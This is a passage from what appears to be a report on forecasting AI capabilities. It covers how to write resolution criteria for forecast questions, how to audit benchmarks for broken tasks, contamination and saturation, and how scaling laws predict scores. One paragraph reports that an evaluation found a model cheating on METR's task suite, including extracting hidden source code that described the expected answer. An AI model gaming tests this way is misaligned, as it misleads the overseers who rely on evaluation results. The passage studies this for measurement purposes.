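| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

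The gains on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath varied widely around those averages, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering were small partly because the budgets were already large. McFadyen and colleagues also reused data from 71 hacking challenges, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

At large budgets, newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks, so a question tied to a small budget may miss some of the progress it is meant to track. Leaving the budget to whoever reports the result also works poorly, because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit.

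The token limit can even change which model scores highest. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four openly downloadable models on three benchmarks with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On school mathematics problems, LLaMA-3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 62% to 49% at 256 tokens, but at 4,096 tokens GPT-OSS 20B led all four models with 95%. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the smallest model scored highest at 512 tokens, and the top two were practically tied at 4,096.

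Some of these changes reflect only how briefly a model writes, because Guedes de Souza and Panisson marked unfinished answers as wrong. Even at the largest budget, Qwen-3 32B left 60% of the science questions unfinished. The study's token limits are also far below the millions of tokens that agents use. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested stronger models on 161 agent tasks. Increasing the reasoning budget from low to high raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 32% to 56%, but GPT-5.4's only from 58% to 60%. GPT-5.4 scored higher at every budget, but a forecast of Gemini's score could have been wrong by 24 points because of this setting alone.

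### Help, success and reliability

Human help includes telling a model that its answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting the model submit repeatedly added 25 points to its score when it was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it wasn't. In programming, automated tests can supply this feedback with little effort. But in research, often nobody knows the right answer yet, so a score that depends on this feedback would overstate what the model can do alone.

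The success rule must also specify which answer counts when a model submits more than one. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most steeply on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A user who receives only the final answer doesn't benefit from a better earlier one.

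Cheating is harder to deal with. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR usually marks runs with cheating as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but this also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. A question about whether the horizon would reach 167 hours would have resolved "yes" if runs with cheating counted as successes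 and "no" under either of the other treatments.

Leaving out the reliability level can make a question far too easy. The curve fitted earlier to Claude Opus 4.5 gave it an 11% chance of completing a 167-hour task. If that curve held for such long tasks, and the outcomes were independent, a model given ten of them would have about a 69% chance of completing at least one. A model that fails almost all month-long tasks might therefore satisfy a rule requiring only that it "can complete" one.

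### Dates, sources and fallbacks

Using the model's release date avoids the ambiguity in Cotra's end-of-2026 deadline, but the rule then has to allow time for a result to appear.

A question should name the organisation or page that will be used to settle it. The Manifold prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required "industry experts" to agree that the milestone had been reached, but didn't specify which experts or how many. A commenter who wanted to bet rejected the rule, saying that such experts are biased.

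A named source may stop publishing, and AI forecasters often have few alternatives. In Costa's collection of 71 quantitative results about AI progress, 52 came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. The rule should therefore name a substitute in advance and say when the question becomes void. Without that last provision, someone may record a "no" even though nobody ran the test. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a council for ambiguous or disputed questions, according to Longterm Wiki, but a council can only interpret the rule, not supply a missing measurement.

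### Metaculus's two questions about general AI

Metaculus runs one question on when the first "weakly general AI" system will appear and another on the "first general AI system". In late July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second. The names explain little of the difference. An early version of the weaker question was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, without the word "weakly".

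To count as weakly general AI, a system must pass four tests, all on a computer. It must convince judges that it is human in a text-based Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. It must also score 90% on Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American school exam), and explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

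The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, which copies the Metaculus rules, requires the test to be "adversarial", with judges instructed to ask demanding questions. The system must also answer exam questions across many fields, solve programming problems and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. A forecaster who expects software to improve quickly and robots slowly could therefore predict dates years apart for the two questions.

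Both questions require a single unified system, so records set by different specialised programs can't be combined to resolve either one "yes". Someone has to put one system through every test, and AI companies have little reason to do so. The Loebner Prize has not taken place since 2019. Earlier medians for weakly general AI were 18 October 2025, according to the Manifold question about weak AGI, and 2 May 2027, in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). The date has moved later even though models have become much more capable, so forecasters may partly be predicting when somebody will organise the tests. One person on Manifold bet against weak AGI by 2025 because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. The harder question's median has barely moved this year; Longterm Wiki recorded it as September 2032 in March.

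### The month-long software task, written out

Neither Metaculus question would show when a model can do a month of software work, since a model could do that and still fail at an Atari game. The running example therefore needs its own question: *on what date will a developer release the first publicly available model with a time horizon of at least 167 hours?* One version uses the 50% time horizon, and the other uses the 80% time horizon.

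| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tasks | METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite of mostly software tasks, or the suite METR names as its successor. Length means METR's estimate of a skilled person's working time. |
| Eligible systems | Any model that the public can download, or pay to use without individual approval, in the version METR tested. |
| Harness | The one METR uses for its main estimate. |
| Inference budget | The one METR uses for that estimate, with no cap on cost. |
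| Human help | None after the task begins, and no feedback from hidden tests. |
| Success | METR's scoring of the finished work. Cheating, as METR defines it, counts as failure. |
| Reliability | METR's central estimate of the 50% horizon, or of the 80% horizon, is at least 167 hours. |
| Date | The day the model becomes publicly available. METR must publish the result within 12 months. |
| Source | METR's time-horizon page or a METR report. An estimate doesn't count if METR calls it unreliable or beyond the suite's range. |
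| Fallback | If METR publishes no time horizons for 12 months, a test by another organisation independent of the developer counts. It must include at least 20 software tasks of 120 to 240 hours, with three attempts at each, and the model must succeed in 50% (or 80%) of attempts. If neither source has produced a qualifying result or ruled one out by the end of 2035, the question is void. |

Some of these choices are debatable. With no cap on cost, the question could resolve "yes" for a model that costs more than the engineer it replaces. The fallback measures success on month-long tasks directly, while METR's horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of many lengths, so the two could give different results. The question excludes unreliable estimates, so METR's horizon can produce a "yes" only if the task suite has enough very long tasks, which Time Horizon 1.1 doesn't. A forecaster therefore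 has to estimate both when a model will have the ability and whether anyone will be able to measure it. Without the exclusion, a "yes" would be easier to obtain but might depend on little more than the shape of the fitted curve.

The 80% version is much harder. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 10.7 times as long as its 80% horizon. If a future model had the same ratio, it would need a 50% horizon of about 1,790 hours, or nearly 11 working months, to have an 80% horizon of 167 hours. After the 50% horizon reached 167 hours, it would have to double another 3.4 times, which would take about 14 months at four months per doubling and two years at seven.

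## Checking whether a benchmark can carry a forecast

A forecast question is only as good as the benchmark that settles it. Forecasters rely on benchmarks because every score has a date and belongs to a particular model, so it can be placed on a timeline. Most benchmarks are also public, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, so other researchers can repeat a test and check the result. And because every model attempts the same tasks, forecasters can compare models released years apart, which they can't do with people's impressions of a chatbot.

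A benchmark that ranks current models well can still be unsuitable for predicting future ones, because forecasting requires scores that keep the same meaning for years and leave room for improvement. An audit should start with the individual tasks, since errors in them affect every trend a forecaster fits to the scores.

### Broken tasks

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from problems that programmers had fixed in 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. In 2024 OpenAI asked engineers to review 1,699 of these tasks, three per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

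By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Either the models had nearly stopped improving or something was wrong with the remaining tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

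In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single problem, but the original fix addressed three, and the tests checked all of them. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

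The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all of these were impossible, no model could score above 84%. But *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists an independent score of 97% for Claude Opus 5. A model with that score fails only about 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required or been trained on the answers, and neither would be evidence of better software engineering.

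OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company then audited that benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

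Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro raise scores instead of lowering them, because weak tests let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the figure from the agent-led review was 4.1%. A forecaster therefore can't correct for broken tasks just by assuming a lower maximum score. An audit of only the failed tasks, like the one of SWE-bench Verified, will miss most tests that are too lenient.

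Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble. FrontierMath is a set of original, very hard problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. After second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about one problem in 20 had an error. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* allowed for errors in 10% of problems, which seemed cautious at the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

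Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. The new version would not have changed the outcome of a forecast about which company would lead, but it might have caused a model to reach 80% earlier than forecast with no improvement in any model.

When a benchmark contains broken tasks, scores often level off below 100%. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, contain errors, so Lee puts the highest score a model can legitimately reach at around 93%. A task may also be broken if several strong models give the same "wrong" answer. This happened with one of FrontierMath's public problems. The models had correctly solved the problem as written, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the wording was at fault. Failed runs can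 also look like failed tasks. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on Tier 4, connection problems affected 8 of its 48 attempts, and most of those 8 were probably counted as wrong answers.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed to this because its tasks and their solutions come from public code that many companies train on. OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One task required a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

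To see how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the solution and could change its approach over 15 turns. A separate model judged how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's ID number.

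This method proves that a model has seen a task, but it doesn't measure how many points the exposure added. To estimate that, researchers can compare scores on tasks the developer has had access to with scores on tasks it hasn't. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and holds the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the other 53. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI held and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 53 problems in the smaller group, the gap on the easier tiers would have needed to be about 15 points to be significant, so this check could easily miss modest contamination.

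Testing models on tasks newer than their training data can give a clearer result. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI suspected its models might have learned about older vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

| Model | ExploitBench | Version from June to August 2026 |
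|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the newer vulnerabilities could be harder to exploit. Even so, the two versions give very different impressions of progress. Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the original and seven times Sol's on the newer one.

For a forecaster, the timing of contamination matters as much as its size. If contamination raised every model's score by five points, the trend would still have the right slope. But people discuss and copy a popular benchmark more each year, so later models are likely to have been trained on more of it, which would make the trend look too steep.

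Test designers can reduce the risk by password-protecting their tasks or adding a distinctive string of text that developers can use to filter them out of training data. They can also keep the tasks private, but then fewer people can find the errors. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's problems, and it took a large review to discover how many of the others were wrong.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. In the table below, the early scores come from *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) for Tier 4 and from Lee for Humanity's Last Exam. The latest scores come from OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its rivals.

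| Benchmark | Best score at or near launch | Best score in early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | 6.3% (July 2025) | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | Single digits (March 2025) | 95.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 13.4% (early 2025) | 65.0%, with tools |

Some of the gains in the table are exaggerated, because Epoch corrected Tier 4 between the two scores and tools raise scores on Humanity's Last Exam. But only the third benchmark in the table still has much room for improvement.

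Scores near 0% or 100% say little about the rate of progress because equal improvements in ability don't produce equal improvements in score. This is easiest to see with the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score. Kaliaperumal fitted a trend to 14 scores on SWE-bench Verified and found that the odds of solving a task grew about 5.8-fold per year. Those scores mix companies' own results with independent ones, and the benchmark's faults affect them all, so the number is only useful here as an illustration. If a model started at 1% and its odds grew at exactly that rate, its score would be

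1% → 5.5% → 25% → 66% → 92% → 98.5%

over five years. The yearly gains would be about 5, 20, 41, 26 and 7 points. Someone looking at the first year would think progress was slow, someone looking at the third would think it was explosive, and someone looking at the fifth would think it had stalled. The underlying rate never changed.

Random error also matters more at the extremes. Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. One more mistake would have cut its odds of success from 40:1 to 19.5:1, and one fewer would have made them infinite. For a model with 20 right answers, one more would have raised the odds by only about 10%. Most leading models scored 0% on Tier 4 in July 2025, so their scores didn't show which of them were close to solving a problem. Later that year, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that its one-problem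 lead was not significant.

Plotting the logarithm of the odds corrects the shape of the trend but doesn't add missing information. A forecaster should give little weight to scores at either end of the scale, and should find out the benchmark's real maximum score before deciding that progress has slowed.

Benchmarks may not last long enough to establish a good trend. Kaliaperumal estimates that GLUE, an early test of language understanding, could distinguish between models for about two years, MMLU for about four and SWE-bench Verified for about two. Three lifespans are too few to establish Kaliaperumal's claim that benchmarks are wearing out faster, but Tier 4 lasted only about 14 months.

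Harder replacement benchmarks often start with scores near zero. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collected 68 unsolved mathematical problems and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each. Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%. Scores have plenty of room to rise, but it will be some time before anyone can measure a trend in them. Tests with a wide range of difficulty stay useful longer, as do tests with no maximum score, such as making a program run as fast as possible.

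### Construct validity

A benchmark with sound tasks and room for improvement may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it names. A test of "reasoning" has low validity if models can pass it by remembering facts. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, AI researchers mostly report scores as if they were capabilities.

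*Measuring what Matters* (2025) is a systematic review of 445 articles about language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The reviewers looked at what benchmark designers do to make sure their tasks represent the ability in question. They concluded that designers need better practices and reporting standards, and published a checklist. They also warned that a weak link between task and ability can lead to unsupported scientific claims and bad policy. Forecasts based on such a benchmark have the same weakness, because scores may rise as predicted while the ability people care about falls behind.

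One way to check a benchmark's validity is to see whether other tests of the same ability give similar results. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle-game benchmark, nearly four times the previous record. But Kaliaperumal reports that on Witness, an independent set of puzzles, the model was statistically tied with two others. He thinks the model's makers may have trained it on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. That would make the record a poor guide to how well the model handles unfamiliar problems. It wouldn't be contamination in the strict sense, since the model need not have seen any of the test's own puzzles.

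Labels such as "mathematical reasoning" also cover abilities that don't develop together. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that in May 2026, when models were already solving research-level problems, GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one question from a set of school mathematics problems. The essay describes such failures as something like careless mistakes and says they probably don't matter much in practice. They are still a good reason to forecast performance on specified tasks rather than on a broadly named ability.

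### Tasks that a program can mark

Test designers have long favoured text-only tasks that have easily checked answers and take a human expert at most several hours. A program can mark thousands of these answers cheaply and consistently.

A benchmark's contents depend on what is convenient to score. On FrontierMath, a model has to submit a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number. This suits problems with a definite result but rules out asking for an elegant proof or a promising new question. On SWE-bench, the tests check how the code behaves, but not whether another engineer would find it easy to maintain.

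Reinforcement learning favours the kind of task found in benchmarks, so extending a benchmark trend to all software work will probably give too early a date. Lee expects the problem to grow as tasks get longer. A month of real work usually involves other people and changing goals, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

Human judges can mark such work, though they are slower and cost more. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* suggests using other established forms of judgement, such as prizes for conference papers or the selection of articles for law reviews. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses private tasks written by professionals and has trained reviewers grade the results. Judges' marks vary, so a forecaster who uses them needs more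 tasks, more judges or wider margins of error.

### Missing data

To predict capabilities from training compute, a forecaster needs data on both for the same models. In August 2026, Costa checked the public record for 62 selected systems. Of these, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both.

All 35 of the open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026. A curve relating compute to time horizons would therefore rest on a few older closed models. It would also help little in forecasting the month-long software task, because the models closest to completing it have no compute estimate.

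The gaps in the data are not random, because they depend on whether the company publishes the compute figure and on which models METR chooses to test. Some statistical methods for handling missing data assume random gaps, so they are unsuitable here. Forecasters can estimate the missing compute and give a range. METR or another tester could also measure some open-weight models, which would connect the two halves of the record.

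Costa's audit is a preprint by a single author. He chose the 62 systems it covers and lists four others that he left out. His counts describe only that sample. They also cover only public information, so the companies may have far more complete data.

### Linking one version to the next

When a benchmark changes, a forecaster has to convert old scores to the new scale or discard them. To compare seven systems on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's suite, Costa fitted the equation

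log₂(new horizon) = *α* + *β* × log₂(old horizon).

Here *α* shifts every horizon by the same factor, and *β* is the slope. If *β* is 1, the new version might make all horizons, say, 20% longer, but the doubling time stays the same. Costa estimated *β* at 1.206, so each doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months even though no model has changed. The five doublings from a five-hour horizon to roughly a working month would take 29 months instead of 35.

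Across the 95% confidence interval for *β*, from 1.021 to 1.390, seven months becomes anywhere from 6.9 to 5.0 months. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. The method also treats the old horizons as exact, although they have wide margins of error. Costa calculates that detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 10% would take about 31 systems instead of seven.

The choice of scale can matter even more than the data. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 using the logarithm of the odds, which looks like a simple shift, but it was 1.312 using plain percentages and 1.984 using the logarithm of the score. MMLU-Pro has different questions and requires more demanding reasoning, so there may be no correct way to convert scores between the two benchmarks.

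Changes that look minor can also make old and new scores incomparable. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens for each FrontierMath problem but reran only some recent, strong models, so older scores on the same chart could come from a much smaller token budget. The safest remedy is to rerun old models on every new version, choosing ones that cover the full range of scores. Epoch reran some notable models after correcting FrontierMath. Where developers have withdrawn the old models, the forecaster should treat the two versions as separate series.

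### When separate benchmarks agree

Many of these faults affect one benchmark at a time, so agreement between benchmarks with different tasks is reassuring. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* compares METR's time horizons with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch estimates from results on many benchmarks. Before METR's test began to saturate, the logarithm of the time horizon was highly correlated with the ECI. Such a strong correlation would be unlikely if either measure depended mainly on broken tasks or leaked answers.

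The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because any two measures that rise over the years will correlate. Contamination and the preference for easily marked tasks could also push both measures in the same direction. Comparing models from around the same date is a harder test. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI, at 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Benchmark results are therefore more consistent about progress over several years than about which current model is ahead, so a forecast of the month-long software task should start from the software scores rather than the overall index.

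## Predicting task scores from training compute

To predict a model's score before training it, a developer usually trains a series of much smaller models with the same methods, measures how they improve as training compute grows, and extends the pattern to the amount of compute planned for the full model.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is the quantity that improves most regularly. If a model gives the actual next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. This is 0 when *p* is 1 and about 0.69 when *p* is one half. Developers average the loss over a large body of text that the model hasn't trained on.

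They estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training text:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* the number of training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, for example, takes about 10^23 FLOP. The scaling law for loss is then

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*,

where *b* is negative and *c* is a floor. No amount of compute brings the loss below the floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

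Suppose that three small models, trained with 10^18, 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, have losses of 2.6, 1.8 and 1.4. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.8 and the second by 0.4. If the improvement halves again, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will have a loss of 1.2. The floor is 1.0 and *b* is about −0.15. Three runs are just enough to determine the three unknowns, so a real fit needs more runs to test whether the curve has the right shape. It also needs careful measurement, because noise that raised the third loss by 0.05 would raise the predicted loss by about 0.10.

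The developer then relates loss to the score on a task. One common form is

score = *s* + *r* × e^(−*gL*),

where *s*, *r* and *g* are constants fitted to the small models. If those models scored 25%, 43% and 59%, then *s* = 0.10, *r* = 2 and *g* = 1 fit well, and a loss of 1.2 gives a predicted score of 70%. A loss of 1.3 would give 65%, so an error in the first step carries over into the second.

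The first step, predicting loss from compute, often works very well. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models trained on particle-physics data and predicted the losses of five larger models to within 1%. The largest of these used 113 times as much compute as any model in the fit. In language models, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that loss follows scaling laws even at a few million parameters, if researchers tune each model carefully. An earlier survey had judged laws from such small models unreliable.

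*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tested both steps on language models, adding an intermediate step that predicts the probability a model gives to the correct answer. The largest run used eight times the compute of any run in the fit, and its loss, answer probability and combined benchmark score all fell on the predicted curves. This is a short extrapolation, though, and the combined score is an average that doesn't show the results on individual benchmarks.

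### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known prediction of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company fitted the loss equation to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fit accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's result on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and the equation

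average of −ln(pass rate) = *αC*^(−*k*),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and *α* and *k* are positive constants. The logarithm gives small models credit for rare successes. A rise from 1% to 2% on a problem counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%.

But the logarithm of the pass rate is undefined when a model never solves a problem, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

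One task that did not follow the trend was Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in the worked examples the model sees first, every good bet wins and every bad one loses, but the real question describes a mismatch, such as a bad bet that won. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this task, so the trend suggested that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did much better.

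OpenAI made this forecast in advance and across a very large gap in compute, but it covered only problems that small models could sometimes solve. The method gives no estimate for problems they never solve, which are often the ones a forecaster most wants to know about. Outsiders can't repeat the fit because OpenAI published GPT-4's training compute only as a ratio to that of the smaller models.

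### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some abilities seem to appear without warning as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not predict it. The paper lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP scored much higher.

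A model's failure at a task can mislead forecasters, because more training compute may be enough to fix it. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands how a word is used. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame, but Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later beat chance without such a change of design.

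*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model must produce a five-token answer and gets credit only if every token is right. If each token independently has probability *p* of being right, the chance of a correct answer is *p*^5. In the example below, the loss per token halves with each tenfold increase in model size.

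| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

On a 100-question test, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next might get two answers right. A researcher would see almost no progress and then a jump, even though the number of wrong tokens had fallen steadily.

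Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also looked at the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving all-or-nothing credit on multiple-choice questions.

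Wei and colleagues had considered this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved while the scores stayed flat. But they argued that the lack of partial credit couldn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. They also couldn't use the loss to predict the scale at which a score would start to rise.

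For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with equal loss did about equally well on 12 sets of tasks, whatever their size. On eight, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and school mathematics in English and Chinese, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exam benchmarks, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer. The Brier score, a squared-error measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily mean the model is better at the task. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their training data and their way of dividing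 text into tokens.

Chance in training can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size from different random starting points. On some tasks the results fell into two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing. The share of successes rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size might see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise by chance. The clusters also appeared in measurements of loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found a likely mechanism in models of 14 to 410 million parameters. An ability appeared abruptly during training when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to for that task.

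A few tasks have a hard threshold built in. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can't solve without a minimum number of layers, no matter how it is scored. This disproves the claim that every jump is an artifact of the scoring method, but an artificial problem is weak evidence about how often real tasks have such thresholds.

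The scoring rule probably explains many of the jumps that researchers first reported. Knowing this helps a forecaster only if a smoother measure starts to improve before the score does, and on some tasks it may not. Even a jump that comes from the scoring rule matters to users if they need the whole answer to be right.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice scores look easier to forecast, because even a weak model gets some questions right. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced each step in calculating a score, using five model families and 12 benchmarks.

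Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On a benchmark of school science questions, this probability rose reliably with compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers divided the probability by the total probability of the listed options, as the test requires. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

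Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from training compute because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the best wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The probability of the correct option has doubled, but the larger model gets the question wrong. A forecaster must therefore also predict how the probability of each wrong option changes. The Brier score doesn't solve this problem, because it too depends on the wrong options.

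### How often the second step works

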